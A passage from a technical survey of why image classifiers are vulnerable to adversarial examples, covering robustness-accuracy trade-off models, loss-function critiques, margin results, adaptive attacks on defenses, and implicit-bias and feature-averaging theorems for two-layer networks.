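| Strong cue only | 95% | 0.199 | 95% | 0.199 |
| Weak cues only | 99.87% | 0.004 | 0.13% | 18.0 |
| Both, in the best proportions | 99.95% | 0.0015 | 0.6% | 15.4 |

On unmodified inputs, the weak cues together are more accurate than the strong cue and have about a fiftieth of its loss. Even the best combination of the two relies mostly on the weak cues, because together they typically shift the log-odds of a class by 18, while the strong cue shifts them by ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. Under the worst-case objective, the strong cue does better than the weak cues.

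A theorem extends this to every possible classifier. If a classifier is wrong on at most a share δ of unmodified inputs, and the attacker's budget is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. This is because on unmodified inputs, the strong and weak cues conflict mainly when the strong cue is wrong, which is 5% of the time. An attacker can create the same conflict in the other 95% of inputs by reversing the weak cues, and a classifier can't distinguish the two situations. To raise its accuracy from 95% to 99%, it must follow the weak cues in four-fifths of conflicts. Under attack, it is then right on only a fifth of the 95% of inputs where the strong cue is correct, which is 19% of all inputs.

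*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) derives lower bounds on the worst-case loss for a range of loss functions, including cross-entropy. These bounds come from the data distribution itself, so more training data would not reduce them.

Tsipras and colleagues also prove which classifier training produces when the model is a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss falls to zero once an input is on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin. When the weak cues are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d) and p is at most 0.975, minimising the average loss gives over 99% accuracy on unmodified inputs but under 1% accuracy under attack. Minimising the worst-case version of the same loss puts no weight on the weak cues, so accuracy is p with or without an attack. This loss is not cross-entropy, but Tsipras and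 colleagues say that the proof adapts to cross-entropy. In this setting, the brittleness comes from averaging over unmodified inputs, and changing the loss function would not remove it.

The model assumes that the strong cue is imperfect. If p were 1, it alone would give perfect accuracy and the theorem would set no limit. One early comparison suggests that photographs might resemble the model. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ perturbation needed to fool a network falls by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The networks also differed in design, so accuracy may not be the reason.

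The model's results do not depend on whether people can see the weak cues. If the cues are pixels, their average is the overall brightness of the image, which people perceive. If we reverse a random half of them, so that those pixels are darker in the class where they were brighter, the combined cue becomes a scattered pattern that nobody would notice, but every number in the table stays the same. The model therefore supports the claim that brittle features can raise accuracy, but it is not evidence that people do not share those features.

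Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the digit, while adversarial training gave weight only to pixels whose correlation was above a threshold that depended on the attacker's budget. A classifier given standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As with the filtered photographs, the average-case objective did less harm when the data contained fewer weak cues.

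Some of the weak correlations that standard training uses may be due to chance. In a sample of N images, a pixel unrelated to the class still has a correlation of about 1/√N with it, or 0.01 for 10,000 images. Standard training can reduce its loss by using thousands of these correlations, which makes the classifier more fragile without making it better on new images.

### What cross-entropy allows a network to ignore

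An adversarial example exploits a network that is too sensitive. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues studied the opposite fault in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), where the picture changes to another class but the network's prediction stays the same. They call this excessive invariance and attribute much of it to cross-entropy.

Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can be run backwards to recover the image. To classify, the network uses only a few of those numbers, the class scores $z_s$, and not the rest, $z_n$. They combined $z_s$ from one image with $z_n$ from another and ran the network backwards. The pictures looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network classified about as well as a ResNet-18, with an ImageNet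 error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient-based version of the attack also worked on an ordinary ResNet-152.

Their explanation uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Since an invertible network loses nothing,

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s).$$

Minimising cross-entropy increases the first term on the right. With ten equally common classes, that term can't exceed ln 10 ≈ 2.30, which it reaches once the scores determine the class of every training image. The second term is then zero. The ignored numbers may contain a complete second description of the object, but using it would not lower the loss. On handwritten digits, a separate classifier given only the ignored numbers had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% from the network's own scores.

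Their replacement, independence cross-entropy, adds an opponent. A second classifier, q, tries to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and the main network learns to make it fail:

$$\min_\theta\max_q\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y\mid z_s)+\ln q(y\mid z_n)\big].$$

They also add a term that encourages the two sets of numbers to be independent. Suppose the ignored numbers end up with no information about the class. If changing the images doesn't add any, and doesn't create class information that can be read only from both sets together, then the scores contain all the class information left in the changed images.

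The method achieved this only partly. The separate classifier's error rate rose from 0.34% to 27.7%, but random guessing would give about 90%, so the ignored numbers still contained a lot of information about the class. The main network's error rate was essentially unchanged, at 0.38%.

To test the effect on classification, Jacobsen and colleagues added a cue to the digit images. In one version, the position of a single pixel indicated the class. In the other, each class had its own type of background texture. At test time, they removed the pixel or assigned the textures at random. The table shows percentage error rates on those changed test images.

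| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures randomised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80 | 87.83 |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09 | 73.71 |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.73 | 59.99 |

All three networks made almost no errors on the training images. With the same invertible network, the new objective cut the error rate by 22 percentage points in one test and 14 in the other. This is good evidence that the objective affects how many cues a network uses, although 34.73% is still a very high error rate for handwritten digits.

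These tests do not measure resistance to small perturbations. If the planted pixel is white on a black background, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can't hide it, so it is a robust feature that people would not use. The experiment therefore shows that cross-entropy can favour robust features that people do not share.

The argument also applies to any other loss that only requires the scores to give the right label, because such a loss leaves a network free to ignore everything else. A more thorough change is to make the network model the whole image. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained diffusion models to learn what images of each class look like, then chose the class under which a new image was most probable. One test used pictures of birds in which the background usually, but not always, matched the type of bird. On the group of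 pictures where each method did worst, accuracy was 79.4% for the diffusion models and 32.2% for standard training. However, the two methods also differed in network design, and the test used unusual backgrounds instead of deliberate attacks.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked an earlier generative classifier and reduced its accuracy to below 5% on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Modelling the whole image may stop a network from relying on a single shortcut, but it did not make this classifier stable.

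### A decision boundary too close to the data

In *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) study the margin, which is the distance from a classifier's decision boundary to the nearest training example. When the margin is small, a small change to that example can flip the classifier's answer.

The argument is about linear classifiers with a score of $w^\top x+b$. If the classes are separable, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the boundary that minimises $\|w\|^2+b^2$, subject to every example's score having the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Minimising $\|w\|^2$ alone under the same constraint gives the widest margin. The extra $b^2$ can tilt the boundary away from that solution when a feature has the same value for every example.

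Suppose one class has features (11, 1) and the other (9, 1). Only the first feature distinguishes them, and the best boundary is where that feature equals 10, a distance of 1 from each class. Weights of 1 and 0 with an offset b of −10 produce this boundary and give the classes scores of 1 and −1, with $\|w\|^2+b^2$ equal to 101. Weights of 1 and −5 with an offset of −5 give the same scores, but the total is only 51. Gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the solution with the smaller total, whose margin is 1/√26 ≈ 0.20, about a fifth of the best one. An attacker can then flip the answer mainly by changing the second feature, which is the same for both classes.

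The general result is

$$\text{margin}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\gamma^2+B^2\sum_k\Delta_k^2}},$$

where γ is the best possible margin, B is the offset that training reaches, and the $\Delta_k$ are the values that all the examples share. Features are low-rank when they vary in only a few directions, so they share many such values. Nar and colleagues infer that cross-entropy is then more likely to produce a poor margin. But B also depends on the shared values. If the second feature in the example were 100 instead of 1, B would shrink to about −0.001 and the margin would be 0.995, almost the best possible. Low rank can therefore cause a poor margin, but it does not always do so.

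Neural networks seem to produce low-rank features. Nar and colleagues trained a four-layer network to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10 and examined the 84 features that feed its final layer. The features varied in only two directions when the network was trained with one common optimiser, while 20 directions accounted for almost all the variation under two other training set-ups.

Their remedy, differential training, applies the loss to differences between examples of opposite classes. In the worked example, the difference is (2, 0), so the shared feature cancels out and training gives it no weight. They prove that, for a linear classifier, gradient descent then finds the widest margin.

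For neural networks, the same idea failed. A wide margin in the final layer did not produce a wide margin in the pixels, because earlier layers can turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the features. Nar and colleagues then switched to a squared loss on the pairs:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\big(w^\top\phi(x_i)-w^\top\phi(y_j)-1\big)^2 ,$$

where φ stands for all the layers before the last, and $x_i$ and $y_j$ are images from the two classes. This worked much better. The network was 94.65% accurate on unmodified test images, compared with 93.65% for cross-entropy, and PGD found no small adversarial perturbation for most of them. Accuracy under a second standard attack was also much higher than with cross-entropy.

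The theorem does not explain this success, because the first pairwise loss also corrected the tilted boundary and did not help. Nar and colleagues suggest that the squared loss leads gradient descent to layers that amplify small changes less. The experiment covered only two classes and predates AutoAttack. Nar and colleagues also concede that poor margins are "not peculiar to the cross-entropy loss" and expect other well-known losses to have the same problem.

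### How replacement losses fared under stronger attacks

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) appeared to show that replacing cross-entropy makes networks more stable on all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

Their complaint is that cross-entropy with a softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. If the correct class leads its only rival by 2, the loss is 0.127, and if it leads by 4, the loss is 0.018. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by making the scores larger, and it never specifies where an image's features should be. Pang and colleagues argue that the features end up thinly spread, with too few training examples near any point to learn a stable answer there. Their replacement gives each class y a fixed centre $\mu_y$, placed as far as possible from the others, and pulls the features z of each image towards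 it:

$$L_{\text{MMC}}=\tfrac12\,\|z-\mu_y\|_2^2 .$$

The network trained with this loss was 24.8% accurate under a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 3.6% for the one trained with cross-entropy. Accuracy on unmodified images was almost the same, at 92.7% and 92.9%. Pang and colleagues had adapted their attacks to the new loss, and one version moved an image's features towards the centre of a chosen wrong class.

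Tramèr and colleagues found that the network's scores were extreme, with the highest near 0 and the others near −200. This made the gradient of cross-entropy a poor guide for attacks, as in the networks that Tsilivis and colleagues tested. Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised the squared distance to a wrong class's centre and repeated the attack for every wrong class, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. Trying every class probably matters because an attack that fails with one centre may succeed with another.

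Tramèr and colleagues also broke a defence that replaced the usual class scores with a code. It trained a set of classifiers to output the digits of a binary codeword for each class, and its reported accuracy of 57% fell to below 5% at almost the same budget. They weakened thirteen published defences in total. They caution that this does not prove the underlying ideas worthless, but it removes the evidence that these two changes to the output and loss made networks robust. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts that many other defences had also appeared robust only because they made gradients uninformative.

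Recent research on new losses has mostly had aims other than robustness. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) scores classes by the distance between an image's features and a point for each class. Pang and colleagues complained partly that a network can lower cross-entropy just by making its outputs larger. This doesn't work with harmonic loss, because multiplying all the distances by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. The main advantage the paper describes, though, is that the weights are easier to interpret. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) tries other distances and compares them on accuracy, interpretability and carbon emissions.

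Methods that aim for robustness tend to include the perturbation in the loss. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) adds a smooth robustness term to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) replaces the loss in adversarial training with an upper bound on it. Both change the loss formula and which inputs it covers.

Objectives that do not use labels have not removed the brittleness either. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues compared 326 ImageNet models in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). Networks that learned their features without labels, and used labels only to train the final layer, were generally less robust to attacks than supervised ones. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) also reports that contrastive learning produces less robust networks than supervised learning. These comparisons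 often change the training data along with the objective, but they do not support the idea that cross-entropy on labels is the main cause.

### Whether an omission can be a cause

Even if standard training never requires stability, that omission may not be the cause of brittleness. Every objective leaves out many things, and most of these omissions do no harm. Standard training doesn't require stability under random noise either, yet standard networks tolerate such noise well, so something other than the omission must explain why they fail under changes chosen to cause errors.

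The success of adversarial training does not refute this objection, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin.

In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, however, the training objective favours the brittle classifier, giving it a loss of 0.004 and the robust one a loss of 0.199. Any optimiser that minimises loss well will therefore produce the brittle one. The objective is then a cause of brittleness in the ordinary sense, together with the data that make brittle cues useful, so the objection that it only leaves something out fails for data of this kind.

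It applies more strongly to the example with features (11, 1) and (9, 1). Both boundaries classify every example correctly, and scaling up the weights and offset of either one brings cross-entropy as close to zero as desired. The objective therefore permits the boundary with the poor margin, but gradient descent produces it. The same is true of the distribution from Ilyas and colleagues on which perfect accuracy does not require brittleness.

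Jacobsen and colleagues' networks are closer to this second case. Once they could predict the label from the planted pixel, cross-entropy stopped rewarding them for learning more, though it did not penalise them for also using the digit's shape. The pixel was presumably easier to learn than the shape.

For photographs, the two possibilities predict different results as training data and network size grow. If the average-case objective favors brittle features because they add accuracy, a robust classifier should remain less accurate on unmodified images however much data it has. If the objective favors neither brittle nor robust features, a large enough robust network with enough data should be able to match a standard network's accuracy on those images.

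## Why gradient descent picks brittle solutions when robust ones exist

When robust and brittle classifiers have the same average loss, which kind training finds depends on the optimiser's implicit bias. Researchers have proved that, for small networks and well-separated data, this bias leads to brittle classifiers even though robust ones exist.

Most of the proofs concern a network with two layers and two classes, y = ±1. Each neuron in the hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the input values, adds an offset $b_j$, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This rule is known as a ReLU, and a neuron is active when its output is above 0. The network's score is a weighted sum of these outputs,

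$$N(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\max(0,\;w_j^\top x+b_j),$$

and the sign of the score is the predicted class.

### A large margin in the weights

With two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yN(x))). A network that classifies every training example correctly can always lower this loss by making its weights larger. Doubling every weight and offset multiplies all the scores by four and changes no prediction, so robustness depends only on the weights' direction, meaning their proportions to one another.

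Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and later Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, worked out which directions training favours. Their theorem covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough that the network gets every training example right, the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i,$$

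where θ contains all the weights and offsets. The problem asks for the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. That amounts to asking for the largest scores from weights of a fixed size, so it is a maximum-margin problem, with the margin measured relative to the weights. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution, much as a flat spot on a curve satisfies the condition for a minimum. It need not be the best solution, even locally.

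For a linear classifier without an offset, the smallest weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the training data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives a simple example of a network where this fails. There are d training points, half in each class, and point i has the value √d in position i and 0 everywhere else. The table compares three networks for d = 1,000, all of which give every training point a score of exactly 1 on the correct side. The first two come from the paper's example, and the third extends the idea. Scaling one layer's weights up and the other's down by the same factor doesn't change any score, so the table uses the scaling with the smallest total.

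| Network | Sum of squared weights and offsets | Shortest perturbation that flips a training point |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, each with a threshold | 2,004 | 22.4 |
| One neuron per point, no thresholds | 63 | 1.4 |
| One neuron per class, no thresholds | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The thresholds in the first network are negative offsets, which keep a neuron inactive until the input has moved halfway towards that neuron's training point. The training points are 44.7 apart, so no classifier could withstand all perturbations longer than 22.4. But the offsets count towards the sum of squares, and a solution with smaller weights leaves them out. Every training point is then exactly where the 500 neurons of the other class begin to activate. A short perturbation can activate all of them slightly, and together they outweigh the one neuron that gives the right answer. In this example, the margin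 in the weights grows from one row to the next, while the input distance needed to change the answer shrinks.

### Proofs for separated points and for clusters

To show that training is at fault, one must first show that a robust network exists for the same data. Vardi and colleagues do this for training inputs of length √d whose inner products are at most cd in absolute value, for some constant c below 1. They build a network with one neuron per example, setting

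$$w_j=\frac{2x_j}{d(1-c)},\qquad b_j=-\frac{1+c}{1-c},\qquad v_j=y_j .$$

The proof takes four steps:

1. For its own example, a neuron's sum is 2/(1−c) − (1+c)/(1−c) = 1, so it is active.
2. For any other example, the sum is at most 2c/(1−c) − (1+c)/(1−c) = −1, so the neuron is inactive.
3. The weight vector has length 2/(√d(1−c)). A perturbation of length (1−c)√d/4 therefore changes any neuron's sum by at most 1/2.
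4. The right neuron stays active and the others stay inactive, so the score keeps its sign.

The inputs themselves have length √d, so this network withstands perturbations that are a fixed fraction of the input's length, however large d is.

Gradient flow finds something much worse. Suppose there are m training examples, a fixed share of them in each class, and

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3\,(\max_{i\ne j}|\langle x_i,x_j\rangle|+1)} .$$

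This requires the examples to be few and nearly orthogonal. At every KKT point, a single vector then flips every training example:

$$z=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad \|z\|=O\!\left(\sqrt{d/m}\right).$$

The attacker subtracts z from positive examples and adds it to the others. If the inner products stay bounded and m grows in proportion to d, the length of z stays bounded too, while the robust network withstands perturbations that grow with √d. With about √d random examples, z has a length of about d^(1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 10,000, that is a length of 10, compared with 100 for the perturbations the robust network withstands.

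The proof relies on the KKT conditions, which make each neuron's weights a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it:

$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\sigma'_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0 .$$

Here $\sigma'_{ij}$ is 1 if example i activates neuron j, 0 if it does not, and between 0 and 1 at the boundary. Because the examples are nearly orthogonal, subtracting z from a positive example cannot raise the sum in any neuron with a positive output weight, and it raises the sums in the neurons with negative output weights. Some of those neurons may be inactive at first, but the assumptions limit how far below zero their sums can be. A small part of the perturbation is enough to bring them all to the activation threshold, and the rest lowers the score from 1 to −1.

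The theorem holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights, provided the loss goes to zero. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so the same one would fool every two-layer network that gradient flow could produce from that data. That would explain why adversarial examples transfer between such networks. The perturbation is also similar in form to the blend of training images that Kumano and colleagues derived.

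Vardi and colleagues ran their experiments on random points with random labels, so no feature could predict a new point's label. They varied the input dimension from 100 to 1,000 and the number of examples from d^0.5 to d^1.5, well beyond the theorem's limit. A single vector much shorter than √d flipped the classification of every training point with a score close to the minimum, and at least 92% of the training set had such scores. Varying the number of neurons from 100 to 8,000 made little difference. Brittleness around training points therefore doesn't require any predictive feature in the data.

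The theorem covers only training inputs, although attacks on test inputs matter more, and it requires the training set to have fewer examples than d, the number of values in each input. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both restrictions by assuming that the data form k clusters. Each cluster centre has length √d, the centres are nearly orthogonal, and every example is a centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1 per value. All examples in a cluster have the same label. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² examples, enough to include every cluster.

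With high probability, every KKT point then classifies almost all new examples correctly. But a single vector of length at most of order √(d/k), a multiple of the sum of $y_j\mu_j$ over the cluster centres $\mu_j$, can flip the predicted labels of almost all of them. A network with one neuron per cluster would be just as accurate and withstand any perturbation of length up to √d/8. When the clusters are tight, flipping even a nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction would take a perturbation of order √d. The bias that protects the network from harmful overfitting therefore also makes it vulnerable to small perturbations.

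### Feature averaging

Frei and colleagues explain the result by comparing the network with a linear score that adds up all the cluster centres:

$$s(x)=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\,\mu_j^\top x .$$

When d = 1,000 and k = 10, with exactly orthogonal centres and five clusters in each class, s has the correct sign and magnitude 1 at every centre. Its gradient has length √(k/d) = 0.1, so the shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero has length √(d/k) = 10. The centres are √(2d) ≈ 44.7 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest centre would flip only at half that distance, about 22.4. With 100 clusters, the averaged score flips at about 3.2, while the nearest-centre classifier still flips at 22.4.

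The attack on a positive example subtracts a tenth of each of the five positive centres and adds a tenth of each of the five negative ones. An example that started at its own centre ends up at a distance of 10 from that centre and 41.2 from the nearest centre of the other class. It still clearly belongs to its original cluster, but its score has fallen from 1 to 0.

Random noise shifts the score far less than the attack does. With a standard deviation of 1 per value, the noise in an example has a length of about 31.6, three times that of the attack, but it typically shifts the score by only 0.1. The averaged score is therefore almost perfectly accurate on ordinary data.

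Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that gradient descent produces this kind of classifier. They studied a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights and exactly orthogonal cluster centres, and trained it on the logistic loss from very small random weights. After enough steps, every neuron that votes for a class has almost the same weights:

$$w\approx\lambda\sum_{j\in\text{class}}\frac{\mu_j}{d},$$

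where λ is a positive number that changes during training. Accuracy on clean data is then nearly perfect, and accuracy under perturbations of order √(d/k) is nearly zero. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies after a finite number of ordinary gradient steps and identifies the actual classifier. One neuron for each cluster would have withstood perturbations of order √d.

The result settled, for this setting, a conjecture in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024). The analysis in that paper also suggests why averaging happens. When the starting weights are tiny, neurons change direction early in training but hardly grow. Every example that activates a neuron pulls on its direction with equal force, however closely the two already align. Suppose a neuron's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with one centre of its class and 0.3 with another. Equal pulls raise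 both and shrink the relative difference, so the neuron turns towards the average. Later training enlarges the neuron's weights but mostly preserves its direction.

Li and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. The positive neurons had nearly the same cosine similarity with all five positive cluster centres, and the negative neurons with all five negative ones. They then merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, replaced the final layer of a pretrained ResNet-18 with a small two-layer network, and trained only that network. They treated the average internal representation of each original class as a cluster centre. The neurons again aligned about equally with all the centres in their group.

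### Finer labels

Training on two labels does not require a network to distinguish the clusters within a class. Li and colleagues therefore labelled each example with its cluster, trained a k-class network with cross-entropy, and added up the probabilities of the clusters in each original class. They proved that gradient descent then aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre. The resulting two-class classifier is nearly perfect on clean data and withstands perturbations of order √d, the largest possible up to a constant factor.

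In experiments on synthetic data, CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, networks trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy on a two-class task than networks trained on two labels. The experiments measured robust accuracy using PGD with an ℓ2 limit. The CIFAR-10 and digit experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, and the two-class task for digits was to tell odd from even.

The size of the improvement on images is uncertain, because Tsilivis and colleagues found that PGD alone can overstate robustness when a network is very confident. The improvement is also limited, since the standard CIFAR-10 networks that Ilyas and colleagues attacked had been trained on all ten labels, and their accuracy still fell to zero at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Ten class names may be too coarse, since a photograph of a cat contains many separate cues. Li and colleagues note that other researchers have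 improved robustness by labelling the parts of objects.

Finer labels alone do not guarantee a robust classifier. Li and colleagues give a counterexample, a network whose score for cluster j is

$$f_j(x)=\max\Big(0,\ \big(\mu_j+\sum_{l\in\text{class of }j}\mu_l\big)^{\!\top}x\Big).$$

At a cluster's centre, that cluster scores 2d, the others in its class score d, and those in the other class score 0. With d = 1,000, the right cluster leads by 1,000, so cross-entropy is nearly zero and the network gets all the finer labels right. But each score still includes the sum over the whole class. With ten clusters, a perturbation of about 15.8 is enough to make a cluster from the other class score highest, compared with 22.4 for a network that keeps the centres separate. With 100 clusters, about 6.1 is enough.

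The robust and brittle networks both fit the k finer labels, and gradient descent finds the robust one. With only two labels on the same images, its implicit bias leads it to the brittle one. Changing the labels changes the training objective, so this remedy works through the objective even though the problem is the optimiser's implicit bias.

### A brittle classifier made of robust cues

Suppose the ten clusters are ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, and each centre stands for what people recognise in that kind. The network that averages them uses only these ten cues. Each cue is hard to reverse on its own, because an attacker must move an example a distance of 22.4 before it is as close to a cluster of the other class as to its own. The network is brittle because it adds the cues together, so ten small changes can have the same effect as one large change.

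The cluster result is the most direct evidence that a network can be brittle without using any cue that people do not share. Nakkiran's black and white squares also contained only an obvious cue, but the network's brittleness depended on noise and wrong labels. The clusters have correct labels, and the network performs well on new examples. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate classifier has to use weak cues that an attacker can reverse one by one. With clusters, a robust classifier is just as accurate, and larger weights bring its loss as close to zero as desired.

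A defender of the features explanation can reply that the average is itself a feature. By the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, it is useful because it predicts the label, and non-robust because a perturbation slightly longer than 10 reverses it. Li and colleagues accept this and present their theorem as a case in which networks learn non-robust features although more robust ones are available. Under these definitions, the theorem supports the claim that networks rely on non-robust features, but it counts against the further claim that such features must be patterns people cannot see.

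The argument assumes that the directions a network averages in photographs match what people recognise. Nobody has shown this, and the theorem is about abstract vectors. The CIFAR-10 experiment comes closest to showing it, since people can name the ten classes. But the average internal representation of cats in a ResNet-18 may include brittle patterns as well as ears and fur.

### When implicit bias produces a robust classifier

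If equal pulls cause the averaging, a different kind of neuron might avoid it. Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version,

$$\frac{\max(0,\,w^\top x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}},$$

which is the ordinary ReLU when p = 1. With a larger p, the neuron responds much less to inputs that do not align with it, and the pull of each example is proportional to the cosine raised to the power p − 1. For the neuron with cosines of 0.6 and 0.3, the two pulls are equal at p = 1. At p = 2 they have a ratio of 2 to 1, the same as the cosines, so neither centre gains on the other. At p = 3 the ratio is 4 to 1, and the neuron turns towards the centre it already resembles most.

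Min and Vidal scale the data so that each centre has length 1. A perturbation of length about 1/√K can then fool the classifier that averages K centres, while fooling the one that keeps them separate takes a length of about √2/2 ≈ 0.71. For K = 10, the averaging classifier fails at about 0.32. They proved these distances for classifiers written down by hand, and conjectured that training would produce the averaging classifier at p = 1 and the separate-centre classifier when p is at least 3 but not too large. Experiments with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions agreed with the conjecture.

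Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Networks with a larger p were more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate on unmodified digits. But the neurons in these networks did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. They suggest that these networks were more robust because their internal representations kept more distinct patterns within each class.

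Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, then proved the favourable half of the conjecture, that for any p above 2, gradient flow on unmodified examples finds a classifier nearly as robust as any classifier can be. The proof uses a squared loss instead of cross-entropy and assumes tight clusters, equal numbers of examples from each, and small starting weights. They also proved that the most accurate classifier for these data is nearly the most robust one, because both assign each example to the nearest cluster.

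These results show that average-case training does not always produce a brittle network when robust ones exist. The outcome depends on how the shape of the data interacts with the design of the neurons. Gradient descent finds the brittle classifier with one type of neuron and the robust one with another, so it is not solely responsible for the brittleness. But changing the neuron does not always help. In an experiment with 20 clusters, Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with tanh, another common choice, and the network did not become robust.

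### How far the theorems reach

The brittleness theorems above cover only two-layer networks. In the same 20-cluster experiment, a four-layer ReLU network also failed to become robust, so extra depth does not automatically solve the problem. But a single experiment on synthetic data is weak evidence about how deep image networks combine features.

The proofs rely on assumptions about the data that are much stricter than they look. For ten orthogonal clusters with a noise level of 1 per value, the condition that Frei and colleagues impose holds only above about 51 million dimensions. If the noise is so small that each cluster has a radius of about 1, roughly 3,400 dimensions are enough. Li and colleagues' proof requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as k^10, but their experiment with 3,072 dimensions shows that averaging also occurs well outside these conditions.

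The pixel values of photographs are unlikely to form such clusters, because two pictures of cats can have very little in common pixel by pixel. Clusters appear more clearly in a network's later layers. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) looks for approximate Gaussian clusters there as a basis for guaranteed robustness. But robustness to changes in a late layer may not make the network robust to changes in the pixels, as Nar and colleagues found when they widened the margin in the final layer.

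The starting weights and the length of training matter too. Li and colleagues' result requires very small initial weights, which practical networks often don't have. The theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues allow any starting weights but describe the limit of endless training. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) show how slowly training can approach that limit. They train two ReLU neurons on two points, −1 and 1, for which the most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent approaches this boundary, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Training may stop long before it reaches a robust classifier, even when implicit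 bias favours one. For the same reason, a real network may be far from the KKT points that the brittleness theorems describe.

Attacks on photographs are much smaller, relative to the input, than the perturbation that defeats averaging, which is about 1/√k of the length of a cluster centre, or 32% for ten clusters. A CIFAR-sized image with every value at 0.5 has a Euclidean length of 27.7, so the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 1.8% of that length. Averaging would have to combine about 3,000 orthogonal features to make a network that fragile, roughly as many as the image has values. If we instead measure the image's distance from the average picture, and its values typically differ from that picture's by 0.25, the number is still about 770. Averaging in several successive layers might multiply the effect, but the theorems do not cover that case.

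Nor can the cluster models explain why robustness usually costs accuracy, because in them a robust classifier is as accurate as a brittle one.

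## Superposition: more features than dimensions

A network can average features together even when it has enough neurons to keep them apart. Superposition is a different source of brittleness, and it arises when a layer represents more features than it has room for. A layer's output is a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. Many researchers assume that each feature has its own direction in that space. If feature i has the value $x_i$ and a direction $w_i$ of length 1, the output is

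$$h=\sum_i x_i w_i .$$

A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear, whether or not it predicts the label. To read feature j, a later layer measures how far the output points along $w_j$:

$$w_j^\top h = x_j+\sum_{i\neq j}x_i\,(w_i^\top w_j).$$

The first term is the feature's own value. The second is interference from the other features, which is zero only if their contributions cancel or their directions are perpendicular to $w_j$. A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than m features, some of their directions must overlap.

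### Why overlap usually does little harm

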